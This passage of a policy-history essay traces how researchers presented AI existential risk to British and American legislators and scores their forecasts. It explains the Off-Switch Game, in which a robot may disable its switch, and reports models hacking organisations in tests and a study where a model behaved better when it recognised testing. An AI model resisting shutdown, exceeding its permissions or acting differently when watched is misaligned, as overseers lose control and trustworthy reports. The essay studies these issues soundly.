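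The closest counterpart to Cotton-Barratt's testimony is *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report on diplomacy that he co-wrote and Finland's foreign ministry funded. It says that superintelligence "could itself constitute an existential risk" if it arrives before researchers work out how to design it safely, and that it could also destabilise international politics or help people build other dangerous technologies. This is much more than he told MPs, though the report, like his testimony, gives no reason for a system to resist correction.

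The report's executive summary names nuclear war and engineered pandemics but not AI, and none of its three recommendations is specifically about AI. They cover research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, exercises for engineered pandemics, and international attention to existential risk in general. The project selected them from more than 100 proposals with help from over 50 researchers and policymakers. The co-authors explain that few existing instruments of government suit a danger like superintelligence, which left even people willing to name the risk to diplomats with little to ask of them.

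Brockman published less himself, but he could have drawn on his colleagues' papers. In November 2016, the month of his first hearing, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released *The Off-Switch Game*, which treats the fourth premise mathematically. One co-author was Pieter Abbeel, who, according to Brockman's statement, divided his time between OpenAI and Berkeley.

In the game, a robot has a plan worth *U* to its owner. It can act at once, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the owner decide. A rational owner allows the plan only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance it is worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), while waiting is worth 6, because the owner will stop a bad plan. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10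 gains nothing by waiting. If the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth less than acting, so this robot has a reason to disable the switch.

This argument doesn't assume conscious or malicious machines, or a scenario like *The Terminator*, and a witness could have explained it in about a minute. It also includes a possible remedy, which is to build systems that remain unsure of what people want.

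CSER's researchers wrote a good deal about how to discuss AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that merely talking about AI as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Many witnesses described AI to legislators as a race.

### What changed in front of officials

Six changes recur, although the last turns out not to be much of a change:

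- Witnesses shortened their horizons. Bostrom answered the Lords' question about jobs "over a timescale of 10 years". He introduced his one long-term point by conceding, "It is not relevant right now to AI systems."
- They used survey figures in place of arguments. Cotton-Barratt relied on AI experts' dates. The Global Priorities Project quotes a similar survey, but warns about its small sample and biased selection, and then explains how a superintelligence might do harm.
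- They left out extinction. In 2018 Brockman warned Congress of an "undesirable environment", which could describe anything from high unemployment to the end of humanity.
- They talked about "safety" or "transparency" when they meant alignment. Nicola Blackwood asked Cotton-Barratt about ways to check that a machine had not learned to do something other than what it was supposed to do. He called this "another form of transparency". But being able to see that a system has the wrong goal is not the same as knowing how to give it the right one.
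- They appealed to national advantage. In 2016 Brockman pointed out that Chinese teams had won the top categories in an image-recognition contest and that South Korea had a billion-dollar AI fund. He closed with "The best way to ensure a good future is to invent it."
- They made modest requests, mostly for research money or, like Brockman in 2018, for monitoring.

Bostrom's requests to his colleagues were also modest. In undated slides on the control problem, he asked for theoretical progress, more trust between AI developers and safety researchers, and a supply of safety experts whom laboratories could hire. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN* recalled him saying earlier that policy could not yet help with AI, except perhaps through funding. This recollection is second-hand, but it fits the slides. Bostrom seems to have told officials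 what he really thought on this point.

### Why witnesses held back

The simplest explanation is that witnesses answered the questions they were asked. Brockman's two hearings are a useful test because he represented the same organisation at both, 19 months apart. He barely touched on AGI at the first and devoted most of his statement to it at the second. The Senate Commerce Committee had announced the first hearing, in 2016, as a broad overview that would include AI's "effects on commerce", and The Register (2016) reported that senators pressed the witnesses on keeping America ahead of its competitors. For the second, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018) put general AI on the agenda.

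OpenAI had also changed by 2018. It now had a charter about AGI and new evidence on the growth of computing power, so the committee's choice of subject probably explains only part of the difference. That choice doesn't explain the missing fourth premise at all, since the chair of the 2018 hearing asked in her opening remarks whether people might lose control of their machines. Another member, Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut, said the issue for her was "more about that general AI", according to the U.S. House transcript, and then asked about diversity and ethics.

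The UN event also counts against this explanation. UNICRI framed it around terrorism and misuse, but Bostrom talked about superintelligence. He had more freedom there because the hosts had invited him and Tegmark to give talks. Tegmark understood the subject to be "how to avoid AI risk".

Lack of time is a weak explanation for how the argument changed in testimony. Time was short in the Lords, where three witnesses had to finish by 4.45 "sharp" and Lord Clement-Jones, the chair, called it "an incredibly high-speed set of questions". But he also said he thought the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand, and he invited them to send more evidence afterwards. Bostrom used some of his time to discuss Canadian research budgets and the resale value of chest X-rays. The explanation is even weaker for Brockman, who could write what he liked in his statements.

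Fear of ridicule is a plausible explanation for the change, although the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had just spent several minutes on *Terminator* and Asimov when Cotton-Barratt began testifying. Blackwood welcomed him with the remark that some of the earlier questions had been "earthbound and some not". A researcher who raised extinction at that point risked ridicule. In 2018 Brockman wrote that other experts had tried to calm panic about AGI by calling it unfathomably far off, and that OpenAI recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He had evidently considered how alarming to sound.

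Some researchers also worried about what frightened politicians might do. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, included "Fearful backlash; clumsy policy" in slides on the political challenges of near-term AI (Dafoe 2019). In the same slides, he described policy as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. He was more direct with people who already shared his concern. At a 2017 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, he said that superhuman AI in strategically important fields was likely within several decades and could pose existential risks. This was a much firmer claim than in his paper with Bostrom, which calls the prospect "speculative".

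Stuart Russell has given the clearest account of choosing an argument to suit officials. He later recalled that he stressed the risk of mass killing to diplomats in Geneva because he hoped this argument would appeal to their governments' self-interest. He was discussing weapons, but his account shows that a witness can leave out his deepest concern for tactical reasons without doubting it.

Some researchers thought that separating near-term from long-term AI was a mistake. Seth Baum, in *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argued that both factions should want AI that benefits society, and that the same norms, research and policies could often serve both. He added that emphasising near-term AI would often be useful, because policymakers were more interested in it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns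 about AI* (2019), also called the divide a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns.

This is a respectable reason for Cotton-Barratt to talk about transparency, which helps with a medical program today and might help with a superintelligence later. But this approach covers only the problems that the two systems share. A program that reads X-rays would not try to stop anyone from switching it off, so a witness who talks only about shared problems will never reach the fourth premise. Officials can also accept the shared measures and conclude that they don't need to think about superintelligence, as the White House did in 2016.

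In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone replaced the single distinction between near- and long-term with four: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A witness could use these to say that the harm might be extreme and is uncertain, that it would come from systems nobody has built, and that some of the preparation should start now. That would have been clearer than calling the danger "long-term", which many legislators took to mean that they could leave it to somebody else.

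Companies also have a commercial reason to change what they tell officials. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI, two years after he openly embraced regulation at another hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. OpenAI was still a non-profit when Brockman testified, so commercial interest is a weaker explanation for his omissions than it would be today.

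### Did softening mislead officials?

The sharpest accusation came after this period, when Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run an AI safety company in London, wrote in *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023) that people in the field were hiding how worried they were in order to look reasonable. They thought this also made things harder for those who were honest. Nate Soares of MIRI made a gentler version of the case in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), arguing that people react better to someone who treats the danger as a sensible worry than to someone who seems embarrassed by it.

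The criticism applies to some of the witnesses of 2015–2018, though none of the critics was writing specifically about them. A legislator normally assumes that an expert on catastrophe who expects one will mention it. When Bostrom talked about health records and Canadian salaries, the peers could reasonably infer that he had no more urgent concern.

The usual reply is that witnesses who ask for something achievable are not lying, and that alarming ones may get nothing. Ted Cruz's career lends this some support. He chaired the 2016 hearing at which Brockman left out the danger entirely. In 2025 he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over as in the *Terminator* films, and Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. That year Cruz also tried to block state regulation of AI and, according to Government Technology, was rumoured to be preparing a federal bill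 instead. But Musk had given him a number, as Cotton-Barratt had given MPs a date, so this is weak evidence about how a senator would respond to an explanation.

The charge of dishonesty is weak against all three witnesses. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged his uncertainty and told MPs that alignment might be hard. Brockman said in 2018 that nobody knew how difficult it would be. FHI submitted its long-term concerns in writing to the Lords committee that questioned Bostrom, so the peers had access to them.

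Bostrom is harder to defend against a charge of serious omission. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence limited its first question to the coming decade, but its last question, about the most important thing to do, had no time limit. Bostrom's answer left out the control problem. Nine months later, in July 2018, he put that problem first when he spoke to the all-party parliamentary groups, to which ministers have no duty to respond.

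## What evidence there is that the testimony influenced governments

In October 2023, the week before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published a paper on the risks of the most advanced AI. Officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems. City AM's *No10* reported that government experts still thought this "highly unlikely", partly because a system would have to stop people switching it off. That condition is close to Bostrom's fourth premise. Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Brockman had all failed to explain the premise to officials, and although someone had explained it by October 2023, it is hard to tell who.

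Testimony changed a government's decision if officials heard it, then did what the witness recommended, and would not have done so otherwise. Transcripts usually show whether officials heard the testimony, and comparing it with government documents often shows whether they did what the witness recommended. It is much harder to establish what they would have done without it. For example, FHI and its partners asked the Commons committee for a commission on AI in 2016, and the committee recommended one, but Nesta had proposed something similar before the inquiry opened, so the committee might have recommended one anyway.

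### Five kinds of result

"Influence" can mean at least five things, and the evidence is better for some than for others:

1. A committee cites a witness's work. The Lords AI committee cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in footnote 9 of its 2018 report, and a programme led by the US Department of Homeland Security cited it in a footnote too. This shows that somebody had the document to hand, but it was about misuse, not loss of control.
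2. A committee adopts a recommendation. The proposed AI commission of 2016 is the clearest case, even if FHI and its partners have to share the credit.
3. A government accepts the recommendation. This is mostly a record of failure. Ministers never set up that commission, and in 2022 they agreed only with the "spirit" of the Lords report on extreme risks.
4. An institution or an official text results. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by Haydn Belfield of CSER, lists Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation among the bodies that the AI community established, because people in that community had proposed and argued for it. But the government was already planning a council for data ethics when Cotton-Barratt testified, and the centre had no special brief for long-term risk.
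5. Officials keep up the contact. In August 2023 Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote a briefing paper to inform the British government's approach to AI risk. Their co-authors included Shahar Avin, who had spoken in Parliament in 2018, and Jess Whittlestone, who had worked on *Future Proof*. This is the best supported of the five.

The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a stronger example of an official text than the British centre. As Pielke describes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of such risks. The department published the first one in autumn 2024. Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The law therefore uses Bostrom's term but only half of his definition, which also covers a permanent, drastic loss of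 humanity's potential.

There is no sign that testimony about AI produced this law. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argues for the legislation by comparing the $16 trillion that Covid had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent the next pandemic. Legislators could vote for the act on those grounds without having an opinion about superintelligence.

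The most direct account of somebody changing an official text comes from an anonymous interview in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021). A person who worked to influence legislators had persuaded a senior congressional aide that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to related ethics research. The interviewee said the aide's boss, a member of Congress, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". If the story is accurate, it passes the third test, because nobody else in the office was likely to have made the change. But it happened in private, so it is evidence for the influence of lobbying rather than testimony.

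### What the institutes claimed

British universities receive part of their public research funding according to a periodic assessment of their work. In 2021 a quarter of the mark depended on "impact", meaning effects outside academia, which departments demonstrated with short case studies. Departments chose the cases, wrote them up and collected the supporting evidence themselves, and they had no reason to include failures.

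Cambridge's philosophers submitted *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, a case study about CSER. It credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with persuading governments around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it. Its specific claims vary a good deal in quality.

| What CSER claimed | Evidence it offered | What the evidence establishes |
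|---|---|---|
| It created the parliamentary group for future generations | A statement from the group's coordinator | The claim is sound. CSER ran the group's secretariat in the first year |
| Lord Bird's draft Future Generations Bill would not exist without it | A statement from a co-chair of the same group | Probably true, but it was a draft bill and not a law |
| It had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI | A copy of the advice it sent | Only that CSER sent the advice |
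| It inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | A statement from a professor at Tampere | Little, without a statement from the ministry |
| OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019 in line with its recommendation | A statement from the Partnership on AI | OpenAI did change its practice, but its own staff had helped to write the recommendation |

The last claim refers to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In the case study, CSER presents the paper as its own work with FHI and does not mention that OpenAI staff were co-authors.

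Six of the 12 supporting items are testimonials. One came from the president of FLI, which had given CSER $1 million, and another from Lord Browne, who was a visiting researcher at CSER by 2021. Both men may have been sincere, but friendly colleagues are poor judges of what would have happened without CSER. None of the six came from a minister or civil servant who had made a decision.

CSER did not mention its written evidence to the Commons in 2016 or to the Lords in 2017. The Lords AI committee appears only because of that footnote. The guideline of 750 words for the details left little space, but this was the obvious place to claim that testimony had changed policy, and CSER apparently had better material to include.

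The University of Oxford had made similar claims for Bostrom in the previous assessment, in 2014. It wrote that his work had "considerable impact on policy" and supported this mostly with lists of lectures, interviews and advisory roles. One example starts with a 2009 meeting at the Royal Society, which Bostrom advised. The society published a report, which was circulated to a US presidential commission on bioethics, and a summary of the commission's day called it "rich in input". The only testimonial came from the BBC's education correspondent. The strongest evidence is that the insurer Amlin liked Bostrom's advice enough to contribute £900,000 to a joint research project, but this shows influence on a company rather than a government. The document predates the testimony given after 2014, so it can't show whether that testimony had any effect.

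### What independent researchers have counted

No published study seems to have counted how often existential risk from AI came up in hearings before and after the witnesses spoke. Researchers could do this for the United States using *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 32,697 records of congressional hearings held between 1997 and 2024. Existing studies address related questions.

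In the largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used language models to find and classify speeches about AI and work among 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total. Of the mentions of proposed responses, 55.2% were about encouraging or investing in AI and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. The categories cover threats to jobs, pay and working conditions but not loss of control. Most legislators find unemployment a more natural subject than extinction, so the share of speeches about extinction is probably much smaller still.

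Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. Leach, who is very critical of the industry, found witnesses and senators repeating that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that America should lead. (Leach counts ten industry representatives, but gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.) Leach gives the example of Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearings, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He knew that some experts wanted a pause, and replied, "I don't think it's going to happen." A witness could evidently convince a senator of the danger without changing what the senator thought Congress could do.

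*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is a cruder survey that covers every member of Congress. One AI model searched for each member's public statements and another scored them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 others. About a third of the 20 were wholly or mainly worried about losing a race with China. The author warns that the scores are noisy, so the exact number is unreliable, but the group is clearly small.

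Bill Foster, who questioned Brockman in 2018, is on the list. Foster has said that he became much more worried over the previous five years, and explained this by comparing AI algorithms with living organisms, many of which have evolved to deceive. He understood neural networks before he heard Brockman, so even the member whom the testimony seems most likely to have influenced may have formed his view for other reasons.

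Advocates of AI ethics, concerned with issues such as bias and privacy, are a useful comparison because they had a larger presence in Washington. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of US federal policy, found that they were remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical questions, but that officials added these to a traditional strategy built on growth and geopolitics. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical concerns as the three most prominent ways of framing AI in American policy debates, and existential risk is not among them.

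In the only randomised experiment among these studies, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*). Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the stories were as persuasive as the expert information. This is weak evidence that a story such as Brockman's boat example may influence legislators as much as Cotton-Barratt's survey figures, because the experiment measured whether offices engaged with the emails, not how anyone voted.

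The most direct evidence from officials comes from interviews by Nathan and Hyams, who spoke to 16 people in 2019 and 2020, including staff in the British government, Congress, the UN and the European Commission. One had read theoretical work on AGI and drawn decision-makers' attention to the danger, but found that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested using the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped to be able to talk to a general about existential risk within a few years without looking like "a doomsday prepper". The sample was small and began with the researchers' trusted contacts, but the interviews support the suspicion that witnesses had some reason to soften what they told officials.

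### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising AI research methods. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, Blumenthal opened with a recording in which software imitated his voice and read remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability.

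Blumenthal then reminded Altman of his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This was more direct than any question a senator had put to Brockman in 2016, but Blumenthal added that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", an answer about as vague as Brockman's in 2018. Two weeks later, Altman signed a public statement that mentioned extinction.

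The same subcommittee heard Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei in July, and a surprising amount of that session was about existential risk, according to *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*. In 2016, by contrast, the subject had come up through a joke about Skynet. In December 2023, senators held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Omaar (2023) gave a sceptic's view in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*.

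The mood had changed by 8 May 2025, at least in the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing that day called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses ran technology companies. Ted Cruz, the chair, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning". Tech Policy Press reported that Altman now called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release.

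The contrast between the two hearings is limited evidence, because they had different committees, titles and witnesses, and the Senate had changed hands in between. Seven weeks after the second, Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, testified at a House committee hearing on competition with China. U.S. Congress (2025) records an opening statement about the last Cold War and a choice between freedom and "digital tyranny". But Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asking whether loss of control by any country, including America, could produce an independent superintelligent actor. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The fear of losing control persisted alongside concern about rivalry with China, and some members came to the subject through that concern.

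### Why 2023 was different

The earlier testimony may have prepared officials. The best evidence is that Britain's AI strategy mentioned the risk of non-aligned AGI in September 2021, well before ChatGPT. But people such as Toby Ord were also advising governments privately, so testimony may not have been the cause. Other officials showed little sign of preparation. The Commons committee did not ask about loss of control when it opened its inquiry in October 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) counts nearly 150 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, and the regulatory measures among them focused on specific uses of AI.

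ChatGPT is a better explanation of the timing. Hawley told the May 2023 hearing that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public. This is unusually good evidence because it is a legislator's own explanation of why a hearing was taking place. But ChatGPT does not by itself explain why people began to talk about extinction. ChatGPT was also available in Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of argumentative articles, found that short-term risks became more prominent after the chatbot's release, while long-term risk did not feature much.

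In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement that Altman signed, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio also signed it. Neither had been among the witnesses of 2015–2022, and both had made their reputations by building AI, which answered the old complaint that the people giving warnings did not work in the field. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, for presenting this warning as the united view of experts when they were deeply divided.

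The third explanation is that people from the same institutes had moved closer to government. TIME reported in 2023 that Whittlestone, formerly of CSER, spent much of her time advising British officials on technical details ahead of the summit. Jade Leung, who had also contributed to *Future Proof*, became chief technology officer of the government's new AI Safety Institute. The people who moved were mostly colleagues of the witnesses, since Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Brockman did not take such posts.

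Critics also thought the network was powerful. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) warned that private interests and effective altruism might unduly influence the institute's predecessor. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous researcher complained that constant repetition was pushing Washington towards a focus on existential risk. Critics have reasons to exaggerate, as CSER did when it was seeking a good mark, but advisers with regular access could take their time explaining the fourth premise to officials.

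The posts cannot explain the original surge of interest, because the government created the taskforce and the institute only after ChatGPT. They probably help explain why Britain responded with a summit and a laboratory for testing advanced models instead of, for example, a programme for displaced workers. Even at Bletchley the participants had "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that British policy has since turned sharply. A policy that depends on a few advisers is easier to reverse than one that a committee has argued for in public and ministers have formally accepted.

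Governments seem to have acted when they did mostly because of ChatGPT, and well-known scientists and well-placed advisers seem to have shaped much of what they did. The earlier testimony may have helped by making some of those advisers familiar to officials, but nobody has shown this.

Recent events in Congress also suggest that visible incidents matter more than hearings. In August 2026 a group of House members asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models under test had hacked other organisations. The following month Rozen, a Reuters reporter, described an unusually broad reaction in Congress after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI might escape human control. The witnesses of 2015–2022 had no comparable incident to cite,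 and the best real example any of them gave Congress was a boat going in circles in a video game.

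## How the forecasts given to officials have fared

Four of the witnesses from 2016–2018 made predictions that can be at least partly checked against events. The table quotes them and gives a verdict as of December 2026.

| Witness and date | Claim | Runs until | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, 24 May 2016, reporting surveys | Human-level AI in almost all domains is "as likely as not" by some date between 2040 and 2050 | 2050 | Open |
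| Cotton-Barratt, same answer | "a 10% chance of seeing it within the 2020s" | End of 2029 | Open, but 10% now looks low |
| Wooldridge, 10 October 2017 | General AI is "not in sight at the moment" | No date | A poor guide to what was coming |
| Wooldridge, same session | Driverless vehicles on motorways within five years are "entirely plausible" | October 2022 | Wrong |
| Wooldridge, same session | Driverless cars will be "the norm" within 20 years | October 2037 | Open |
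| Bostrom, 10 October 2017 | "not clear that it will be a dominant driver of worker displacement" over ten years | October 2027 | Open, but holding up |
| Brockman, 26 June 2018 | "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years" | June 2023 | Right |
| Brockman, same statement | Computing power for the largest training runs will keep doubling every 3.5 months | No date | Wrong |
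| Brockman, same statement | AGI's challenges "may happen sooner than is commonly believed" | No date | Open, but looking right |

### General AI

Nobody has yet built an AI that matches people in almost all domains. The figures that Cotton-Barratt gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee are probabilities, so a single outcome can't prove them right or wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 10% forecast that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2029 will score 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecast of no chance would score 1 or 0 respectively. The two forecasts score similarly in either case, although officials would need to prepare very differently for a 10% chance than for no chance.

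The most striking evidence that 10% was too low comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The problem was 167 years old and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In 2016 Nick Jennings had told MPs that general AI was "a really long time into the future". The proof doesn't refute that, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A program can check each answer automatically, so developers can reward a system for being right.

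Forecasts about software have fared similarly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.

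The trend is more certain than any single estimate. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10% but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

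AI does much worse when the work needs judgement. For an update in November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both can be true only if the agents' ability varies greatly from task to task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives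 task lengths 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data.

Since Brockman defined AGI by economically valuable work, paid work is the fairest test of his forecast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is still under half, and it leaves out every job that needs a body. AGI in Brockman's sense has not arrived, but "sooner than is commonly believed" looks good beside what others said at his hearing, where the chair called AGI "decades away" and the government's own witness said "for decades if at all". Those two forecasts are also still open. The arrival of AGI could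 prove them wrong at any time, but nothing can prove them right before the late 2030s. (Brockman's earlier range, ten to a hundred years from November 2016, was so wide that it could hardly fail.)

There is also some sign of the feedback in Bostrom's second premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The early part of an intelligence explosion might look like this, though a doubled pace is not itself an explosion.

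Wooldridge's claim to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is harder to judge, because he was talking about conscious machines that could hold a conversation. Five years later ChatGPT could hold a conversation, but nobody has shown that any machine is conscious, and it isn't clear how anyone would. His answer fairly described the systems of October 2017, though Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, four months earlier. Bostrom said in the same session that it was an open question how far AI's reasoning and grasp of language would improve in a decade, and his answer has held up better.

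### Computing power

Brockman correctly predicted that the computing power used in the largest training runs would keep growing substantially for five years, but he was wrong to expect the existing trend to continue. That trend, a doubling every 3.5 months, would have meant growth by a factor of almost 11 each year, or about 145,000 over five years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4–5x per year* (2024) that computing power actually grew by a factor of four to five each year, or between 1,000 and 3,000 over five years.

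Even the slower rate was enough to produce GPT-4, and spending is still growing. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' 2026 capital spending at 77% more than in 2025. The important point for legislators was that computing power would keep rising fast.

### Driverless cars and jobs

Wooldridge called it "entirely plausible" that driverless cars would be using British motorways by October 2022. None were, and Parliament passed the law meant to allow them only in May 2024. The failure is milder than if he had said "certain", but he also said that "the technology is solved", which was wrong, and that little remained except rolling the cars out and settling the social and legal issues.

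Even Waymo, the American leader, has had trouble on motorways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and its own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Bostrom had told the peers only that ten years "may be enough to start to see an impact" from self-driving cars, which was right for at least some American cities.

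Bostrom's forecast about jobs has ten months left and will probably turn out to be right, since nobody has shown that AI is the main cause of displacement in Britain or America. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study lists AI as a possible cause. It attributes the gap to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs, so few of those affected are displaced workers in the usual sense.

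The peers were worried about different workers. Wendy Hall, on the same panel, gave truck drivers as her example of people who would lose their jobs. She thought machines would not be able, within ten years, to supply the empathy needed in caring for the elderly. No one on the panel singled out office workers.

### Alignment and opacity

Cotton-Barratt told MPs that alignment might turn out to be easy or hard. This forecast can't be wrong, because it allows both outcomes, and no benchmark shows which is true. He also said that having systems to experiment on would make the work easier, and researchers now have them.

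Some of the results are encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But somebody first had to define each fault and find a way to measure it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would survive outside a test.

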